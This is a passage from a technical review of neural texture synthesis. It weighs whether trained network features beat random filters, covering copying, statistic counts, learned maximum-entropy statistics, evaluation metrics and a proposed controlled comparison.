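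The polka-dot sample has an SSIM of 0.65, which is very high for an image that began as noise. The other ten samples average 0.10. A score of 0.65 means that most of the dots are in nearly the same places as in the example, so the model probably reproduced much of the original image instead of making a new one. The LPIPS averages support this, since they imply a value between about 0.09 and 0.30 for the polka dots, compared with an average of 0.52 for the rest.

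The SSIM of 0.65 could come from chance alignment rather than copying, because polka dots are regular and only one sample was measured. The plain areas between the dots can't explain the score alone, since the same calculation gives VGG-19 at most 0.26 on this texture, and GramStatTexNet averaged 0.17 over five runs from different starting noise. The random-filter network's zero padding makes an unshifted copy more likely.

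The random filters' lead on LPIPS depends on this one image, which may be a copy. Without it, they score 0.52, slightly worse than VGG-19's 0.51, while VGG-19 still scores better on DISTS and the two still tie on DreamSim. The other ten textures show no comparable sign of copying, since their average SSIM is the same as for GramStatTexNet, which uses far fewer statistics than an image has pixel values.

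### How much the small differences mean

DuTell and colleagues used their own model to synthesize each of the 11 textures from five different noise images. Based on the spread of these results, an average over 11 textures varies by chance by about 0.006 for DISTS and DreamSim, and by 0.015 for LPIPS. If the other models vary about as much, VGG-19's lead of 0.04 on DISTS is too large to be due to chance for these textures, but the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on LPIPS could be. The results could still differ for other textures, since 11 is a small sample.

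The amount of optimisation also differed between the models. In a separate timing test, VGG-19 took 6.9 seconds to synthesise an image and 6.9 milliseconds to compute its statistics once, so it could have computed them at most 1,000 times per image. If the VGG-19 samples in the table come from the same settings, the random-filter model had at least 20 times as many steps, though its optimiser was different and less efficient per step. Wallis and colleagues found that 200 iterations largely fix the coarse structure of VGG-19 textures, and that further iterations mostly remove fine noise. More steps might therefore have improved VGG-19's scores somewhat, but probably wouldn't have changed the large structures in its textures.

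The treatment of the image borders has a large effect on the scores. DuTell and colleagues tested two versions of GramStatTexNet with the same type of filter and the same number of statistics. One version joined opposite edges of the image, and the other separated them with a border of zeros. The zero border improved DISTS from 0.34 to 0.29 and LPIPS from 0.60 to 0.53. These differences are larger than those between random filters and VGG-19. Much of the gain may come from no longer assuming that opposite edges join up, which is rarely true of photographs, and some may come from extra information about position.

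Using more statistics can also improve the scores, even if the filters are no better. When DuTell and colleagues synthesised six textures at different sizes, using 28,929 statistics each time, the smaller images scored much better.

| Image size | Statistics per pixel value | DISTS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

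Shrinking a photograph also changes its texture, so the number of statistics may not explain the whole improvement. But at 256 × 256 pixels the random-filter model has 2.7 statistics per pixel value and VGG-19 has 4.3, while GramStatTexNet has 0.15. So the table of 11 textures can't show whether random filters score better than designed ones because their statistics are more useful or because there are far more of them. The same doubt applies to VGG-19's lead over the random filters, although the difference in number is much smaller.

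### Removing statistics

DuTell and colleagues tested how many statistics their own model needs by removing some and repeating the synthesis. They first grouped the products of pairs of maps by what the two maps have in common. For example, one group contains products of maps that differ only in orientation.

| Change to the model | Statistics kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest family, which mixes phase types | 15,336 | Visibly degraded |
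| Remove only that family | 13,593 | Little visible loss |
| Keep only the families closest to Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics | 1,758 | Only coarse resemblance |
| Remove products of unoriented maps with other maps | 23,682 | Visibly disrupted |

In the first two rows, the smaller set, with 13,593 statistics from many families, does better than the larger set from a single family, so the number of statistics is a poor guide to quality. The last row shows that even a large model can depend on one kind of measurement.

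Randomly chosen statistics made better textures than the same number chosen for telling textures apart, both in the example images and in the scores for the 141 textures.

A random choice of statistics includes some from every large family. Of 1,000 statistics chosen at random, about 530 will come from the largest family, about 180 from the products with unoriented maps, which proved so important, and about eight from the products of blurred images. The trained ranking puts the products of blurred images at the bottom, although errors in an image's large-scale brightness or colour are immediately noticeable.

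DuTell and colleagues see a parallel between their result and the success of random filters. The parallel is reasonable but incomplete, because they chose randomly among products of designed filters that already cover a wide range of scales and orientations. Their result supports the idea that broad coverage matters more than selecting the most distinctive features, but it doesn't show that random filters provide this coverage as efficiently as designed ones.

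The 1,000 random statistics that were sometimes enough equal only 0.5% of the number of pixel values, so an acceptable texture made from them is very unlikely to be a copy. DuTell and colleagues tested the random-filter model only at its full size. Reducing its statistics in the same way would test its quality separately from its tendency to copy. If 5,000 randomly chosen products of random filters still gave good textures, the number of statistics could no longer explain the model's success.

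## What training adds to texture statistics

Random filters can rival VGG-19 when a new image has to match hundreds of thousands of statistics. Training may matter more when there are only a few hundred, because each must carry more information about the texture. Trained features may also be better at grouping textures the way people do, an ability that synthesis doesn't test. Two studies from 2026 are directly relevant to these possibilities, but neither includes an untrained network for comparison.

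### Learning statistics by removing noise

VGG-19's features are a by-product of learning to recognise objects. Zhao and Simoncelli instead trained a network to find statistics that describe textures. They used the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of an image x is

p(x) = (1/Z) exp(−Σ_k λ_k f_k(x))

The statistics f_k are the same for every texture, but each texture has its own weights λ_k. The number Z makes the probabilities of all images add up to one.

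For example, the statistics for a single pixel could be its value and its square. If their averages for some texture are 2 and 5, the variance is 5 − 2² = 1, the weights are −2 and 0.5, and p is a bell curve centred on 2. The averages and the weights determine each other, so either list describes the texture.

Computing Z for real images would mean adding up over every possible image. Zhao and Simoncelli avoid this by training on noisy images. The best estimate of the noise in an image depends on how log p changes with each pixel, and Z drops out because it doesn't depend on the pixels. Each training step works as follows:

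- The program adds noise to a small patch of texture.
- One network looks at the clean patch and produces 512 weights.
- Another network looks at the noisy patch and computes 512 statistics.
- The program multiplies each statistic by its weight, adds up the results and differentiates the sum with respect to the noisy pixels. This gives its estimate of the noise.
- It then changes both networks slightly to make the estimate more accurate.

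The clean patch affects the estimate only through the 512 weights, which are far too few to describe each of its 49,152 pixel values, so the networks can do well only if the statistics capture what matters about the texture.

For training, Zhao and Simoncelli cut the photographs in a large version of ImageNet into 128 × 128 pixel patches and kept the million most uniform. They measured uniformity by filtering each patch at several scales and orientations and checking how much the response strength varied across the patch.

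### 512 statistics against 176,640

The 512 learned statistics equal 1% of the number of pixel values in a patch. The VGG-19 model that Zhao and Simoncelli used for comparison has 176,640 statistics, or 3.6 times the number of pixel values. They made ten samples with each model for each of the 5,640 photographs in the Describable Textures Dataset, and compared the DreamSim scores with a significance test.

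| Photographs | Number | Learned statistics better | VGG-19 better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More uniform | 599 | 411 | 118 | 70 |
| Less uniform | 5,041 | 1,987 | 1,994 | 1,060 |

The learned statistics did better on 69% of the more uniform photographs, and VGG-19 did better on 20%. On the others, neither had an advantage. The more uniform photographs are those that would have passed the selection for the training patches, so the learned model did better on the kind of image it was trained on. The test is still fair because uniformity is part of what makes an image a texture.

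But the size of the advantage depends on the measure. Zhao and Simoncelli also used nine large photographs of materials such as grass, pebbles and cloth, and compared 10,000 crops of each with 10,000 synthetic images. As a check, they included pairs of real crops, because two crops of the same material should measure as more alike than a crop and a synthetic image. The table shows how many of the nine materials had each result.

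| Measure | Learned statistics closer | VGG-19 closer | Two real crops closest of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| DISTS | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| LPIPS | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The learned statistics do better on DreamSim, the most credible of the three metrics, but they did much worse than VGG-19 on pebbles, with a distance of 0.33 against 0.22. LPIPS never rated two real crops as the closest pair, so its scores are weak evidence about textures, including its scores for random filters.

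Training accounts for only part of the reduction from 176,640 statistics to 512. Much of the VGG-19 list is redundant, since Gatys and colleagues cut it to 10,400 with little loss and to 1,024 with some. The comparison with hand-chosen statistics is more informative. Zhao and Simoncelli found that the 512 learned statistics produced significantly better textures than the colour version of Portilla and Simoncelli's model, which has about 3,000 distinct statistics. Some of this gap may depend on settings, because Brochard and colleagues got better textures from the older model by giving it more scales and orientations than its default.

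The paper does not include a run of the same networks with random weights. Its baselines are VGG-19, the hand-chosen statistics and µNCA. Random weights would probably do much worse with only 512 statistics. The single example by De Bortoli and colleagues, which used random filters and 2,688 averages, is weak evidence for this. DuTell and colleagues sometimes needed only 1,000 randomly chosen statistics, but these came from designed filters. Training probably reduces the number of statistics a good texture needs, but nobody has measured by how much.

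### A trained network that failed

Zhao and Simoncelli first computed the statistics with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. This approach "completely failed" to generate textures, although a network of nearly the same design worked well for producing the weights.

They attribute the failure to the ConvNeXt's architecture. The program estimates the noise by differentiating the statistics, so the network's derivatives must behave like a good denoiser. Successful denoisers such as the UNet have separate routes for fine and coarse detail, but a ConvNeXt computes one scale after another, so fine detail has no route that avoids the coarser layers.

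Replacing the ConvNeXt with the first half of a UNet, and averaging each feature map at every scale, greatly improved the textures. Zhao and Simoncelli improved them further by using two of these half-networks, which have the same design but learn different weights. Each statistic is the average product of a feature map from one network and the corresponding map from the other. This is like one entry of a Gram matrix, but a Gram matrix includes every possible pair of maps, while this model uses 512 pairs shaped by training. Doubling the number of pairs to 1,024 made no noticeable difference.

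Training on suitable images, with an objective designed for textures, evidently doesn't make up for an unsuitable architecture. This is consistent with the poor style transfer of trained ResNets and with the random-filter experiments, where mixing filter sizes gave the largest improvement. Direct access to several scales seems to help whether or not the filters are trained.

However, the ConvNeXt may have failed because it never learned to remove noise. If so, the result is weak evidence about the features it would learn from another task.

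### Two ways to sample from one model

The learned model can produce a texture from either of its two lists, the statistics or the weights. Statistics matching follows the usual method, adjusting a noise image to match the learned statistics. Diffusion sampling uses the weights and also starts from noise, but in each of 1,000 steps it removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

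Both methods change the image by a weighted sum of the statistics' derivatives. In matching, the current mismatch determines each statistic's weight, so later steps can correct earlier errors. In diffusion, the program computes the weights for every step from the example alone.

Matching gave better DreamSim scores on almost all the photographs. Zhao and Simoncelli suspect this is because their model assumes a noisy texture has the same mathematical form as a clean one, which is only approximately true. Diffusion relies on this assumption at every noise level, while matching needs only the statistics of the clean image.

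The ranking is less clear when variability counts. For the nine large photographs, Zhao and Simoncelli computed the FID, which compares the set of synthetic images with the set of real crops. Lower is better, and the score rises if the synthetic images look wrong or vary less than the crops. Matching the learned statistics did better than VGG-19 on six of the nine materials, but diffusion did better than matching on five. The difference was large on marble (47 for diffusion and 138 for matching).

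Matching may reduce variety, as Häggbom and colleagues found with time series. The FID can't confirm this, because it combines quality and variety in a single number and relies on a network trained to recognise objects. But the difference between the two sampling methods shows why trained and random features have to be compared using the same one.

### Blending two textures

Zhao and Simoncelli also averaged the statistics of two textures and synthesised an image from the average. VGG-19 statistics produced a patchwork of the two textures, while the learned statistics produced a uniform texture with intermediate features.

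The patchwork arises because a Gram matrix is an average over positions, so an image that is half bark and half brick has almost exactly the average of the two textures' matrices. Smooth blending does not require training, since Portilla and Simoncelli's untrained model can also produce it. They reported patchworks in 2000, when they averaged raw products. Zhao and Simoncelli instead averaged the model's own parameters, which include normalised correlations, and got uniform blends. The way the statistics are expressed can therefore determine whether textures blend, even when the filters are the same.

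### Grouping textures as people do

People call a zebra and a deckchair "striped" although their stripes differ in width and colour. Features learned from photographs might reflect such categories better than random features.

De Paolis and colleagues compared 12 trained networks with human categories. For each of five layers, a program merged photographs with similar Gram matrices into 47 groups, the number of human categories, without using the category names.

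The best result, about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5, is like narrowing the choice from 47 categories to about seven.

In most networks, the agreement increased with depth and was highest in the last of the five layers. Receptive fields and most of the Gram matrices also grow with depth, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the networks learn more about textures from layer to layer. A random network with the same architecture would have the same receptive fields and the same number of statistics, but De Paolis and colleagues didn't test one, so it is unknown how much of the 2.7 bits comes from training. A simple baseline, such as grouping by colour, would also have helped to interpret the number.

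The comparison with Brain-Score can't fill this gap because it varies only the networks' architecture. All 12 networks learned the same task from the same photographs. None of the seven correlations, which ranged from −0.03 to −0.26, was significant. With only 12 networks, five of them versions of ResNet, a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.58 to be significant.

Good grouping also conflicts with good synthesis. A representation has to ignore the colour and width of the stripes to group the zebra with the deckchair, but it has to preserve both to synthesise a zebra's coat. DuTell and colleagues saw a related conflict between their trained ranking and synthesis. Better agreement with human categories would therefore be a benefit of training, but wouldn't explain why trained features make good textures.

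*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* compares networks with people more directly. In July 2026, de Paolis and three co-authors reported how well 51 people could tell apart photographs and three kinds of synthetic texture: VGG-19's, Portilla and Simoncelli's, and simple patterns of black and white squares. They then checked whether each network's features kept the same photographs close together when a synthetic version replaced each one. The results correlated strongly with human performance for three vision transformers, which combine information from the whole image at every layer, but not for VGG-19.

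This is weak evidence about training, since all four networks are trained. It is also weak evidence about architecture, because each correlation rests on only six points, one for each pair of the four kinds of image. Three of those pairs include the black and white squares, which people recognised easily, so a network could get a high correlation largely by treating the squares as unlike the other three kinds.

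The features may not have been comparable either. The paper describes averaging the transformers' features over the whole image but mentions no such step for VGG-19. If VGG-19's features were not averaged, they would change a lot whenever details appeared in different places in a synthetic texture. Using Gram matrices for VGG-19 would have removed this problem.

The choice of training task can also matter. *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020) compares a learned texture model with recordings from 103 neurons in V2, an early area of the visual cortex, for textures from 15 families. Pretrained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks classified textures more accurately than the new model but matched the recordings less closely.

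### From synthesis to representation

A convincing texture shows that the statistics were sufficient to reproduce that example's appearance. It does not show that the network learned the structure of the material or that it uses these statistics to recognise things, though people often draw both conclusions.

Even statistics that are sufficient for synthesis can miss visible differences between images. Zhao and Simoncelli searched for images that match one model's statistics while differing as much as possible according to the other's. Images that matched VGG-19's statistics could contain glaring high-frequency noise. After they added a single statistic to prevent this, small patches of stripes and changes in local brightness appeared instead. The learned statistics also allowed small oriented artefacts in most of the test textures.

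Ordinary synthesis rarely produces such images because it doesn't search for them, but it has the same weakness. Zhao and Simoncelli had to start VGG-19's synthesis from very faint noise, since stronger noise left high-frequency artefacts that matching the statistics didn't remove. A good texture shows that the statistics were sufficient for the images the optimiser tends to reach from a particular start.

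We can't conclude that the network learned the structure without knowing how often an untrained network would succeed. Suppose trained features gave convincing textures for 95% of materials and random features for 80%. A success would then be only about 1.2 times as likely with training as without it, so it would be weak evidence of learning. A success with 512 statistics could be much stronger evidence, but only if random features usually fail with that number.

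A simple classifier can identify an object's class from the Gram matrix, but this doesn't show that VGG-19 relies on the information in that matrix. VGG-19 never computes a Gram matrix. The synthesis program computes it from the network's feature maps, which the network itself passes to the next layer with their positions intact.

Testing whether a network uses texture requires changing an image's texture and checking whether the network's answer changes. De Paolis and colleagues cite experiments of this kind by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, tended to classify images by texture rather than shape. Later studies found information about both texture and shape in the networks' layers and traced the preference for texture mainly to the final decision stage. These results support the view that trained networks use texture, but they come from classification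 experiments and do not depend on texture synthesis.

### The comparison that is missing

A test of what training contributes to synthesis would compare trained and random weights in the same architecture, with the same number of statistics, and measure both quality and variability. Earlier experiments came close to this. He et al. kept the architecture and the number of statistics fixed, but that number was very large. De Bortoli et al. used far fewer statistics but showed only one example.

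Experiments should vary the number of statistics, perhaps from 500 to 100,000. If trained and random weights did equally well at every size, training would add nothing that the measures can detect. If random weights matched trained ones only at large sizes, the difference in size would show how many extra statistics can replace training. If random weights did worse at every size, the trained features would contain something that more random filters can't supply.

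Principal component analysis, which Gatys and colleagues used to reduce the statistics, is computed from images, so it would add some information about those images to the random filters' statistics. The trained and random networks should therefore use the same reduction method, and a version with randomly chosen combinations in place of the principal components would show how much the analysis itself contributes.

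The random weights need a suitable scale, and testing several draws would show how much the results depend on the particular weights. The trained and random networks should start from the same noise and use the same optimiser. The results should include the final loss, so that readers can tell whether a poor texture comes from the statistics themselves or from the optimiser failing to match them.

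Researchers could measure variability using large photographs with many repeated elements, like the nine that Zhao and Simoncelli used. Different crops of one photograph show how much real samples of the material differ. Synthetic images that differ from one another much less than the crops do have lost variety, and any that are much closer to the example than other crops are have probably copied it. Human observers could judge quality separately.

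### Fixed, random and adjusted filters

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, October 2026) supplies part of the design, but for classification. It describes a convolutional network whose starting weights are wavelets. With these weights, the network computes the scattering transform, which repeatedly filters an image, takes the strength of each response and finally averages over positions.

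The table compares three versions of this architecture by the percentage of new images each classified correctly. In the first, the wavelets stayed fixed and only the final classifier was trained. In the second, the filters started from random weights and the whole network was trained. In the third, the filters started as wavelets and were adjusted during training.

| Dataset | Fixed wavelets | Random start, then trained | Wavelet start, then trained |
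|---|---|---|---|
| Describable Textures, 10% of training images | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 |
| Describable Textures, all training images | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| MinC-2500 (materials) | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 |

On the Describable Textures Dataset, a network that learned its filters from scratch did no better than one with fixed wavelets. It had only 64 training images per category and classified about 99% of them correctly, so it had largely memorised them. Learned filters were clearly better on EuroSAT and MinC-2500, which have well over a thousand images per category. Starting from the wavelets and adjusting them through training helped on every dataset. Whether trained filters beat untrained ones therefore depends on the amount of data and the starting weights.

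The study didn't test random filters without training them, so it doesn't show how well they would do. Zhang and colleagues also synthesised textures, but only from the fixed wavelets. They matched the average responses and the correlations between colours, adjusted the final colours to match the example's, and judged the results by eye without measuring variability.

They argue that the similarity can't come from copying the example's layout, because synthesis starts from independent noise. That doesn't follow, since other models have started from random values and still returned the original image or a shifted copy of the original sound. Copying may still be unlikely here, because a network has far fewer average responses than products of responses.

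Their design could be extended to synthesis fairly easily. The three networks share an architecture, so matching average responses gives each the same number of statistics. A fourth network with fixed random filters, and several textures made with each network, would provide most of the missing comparison.
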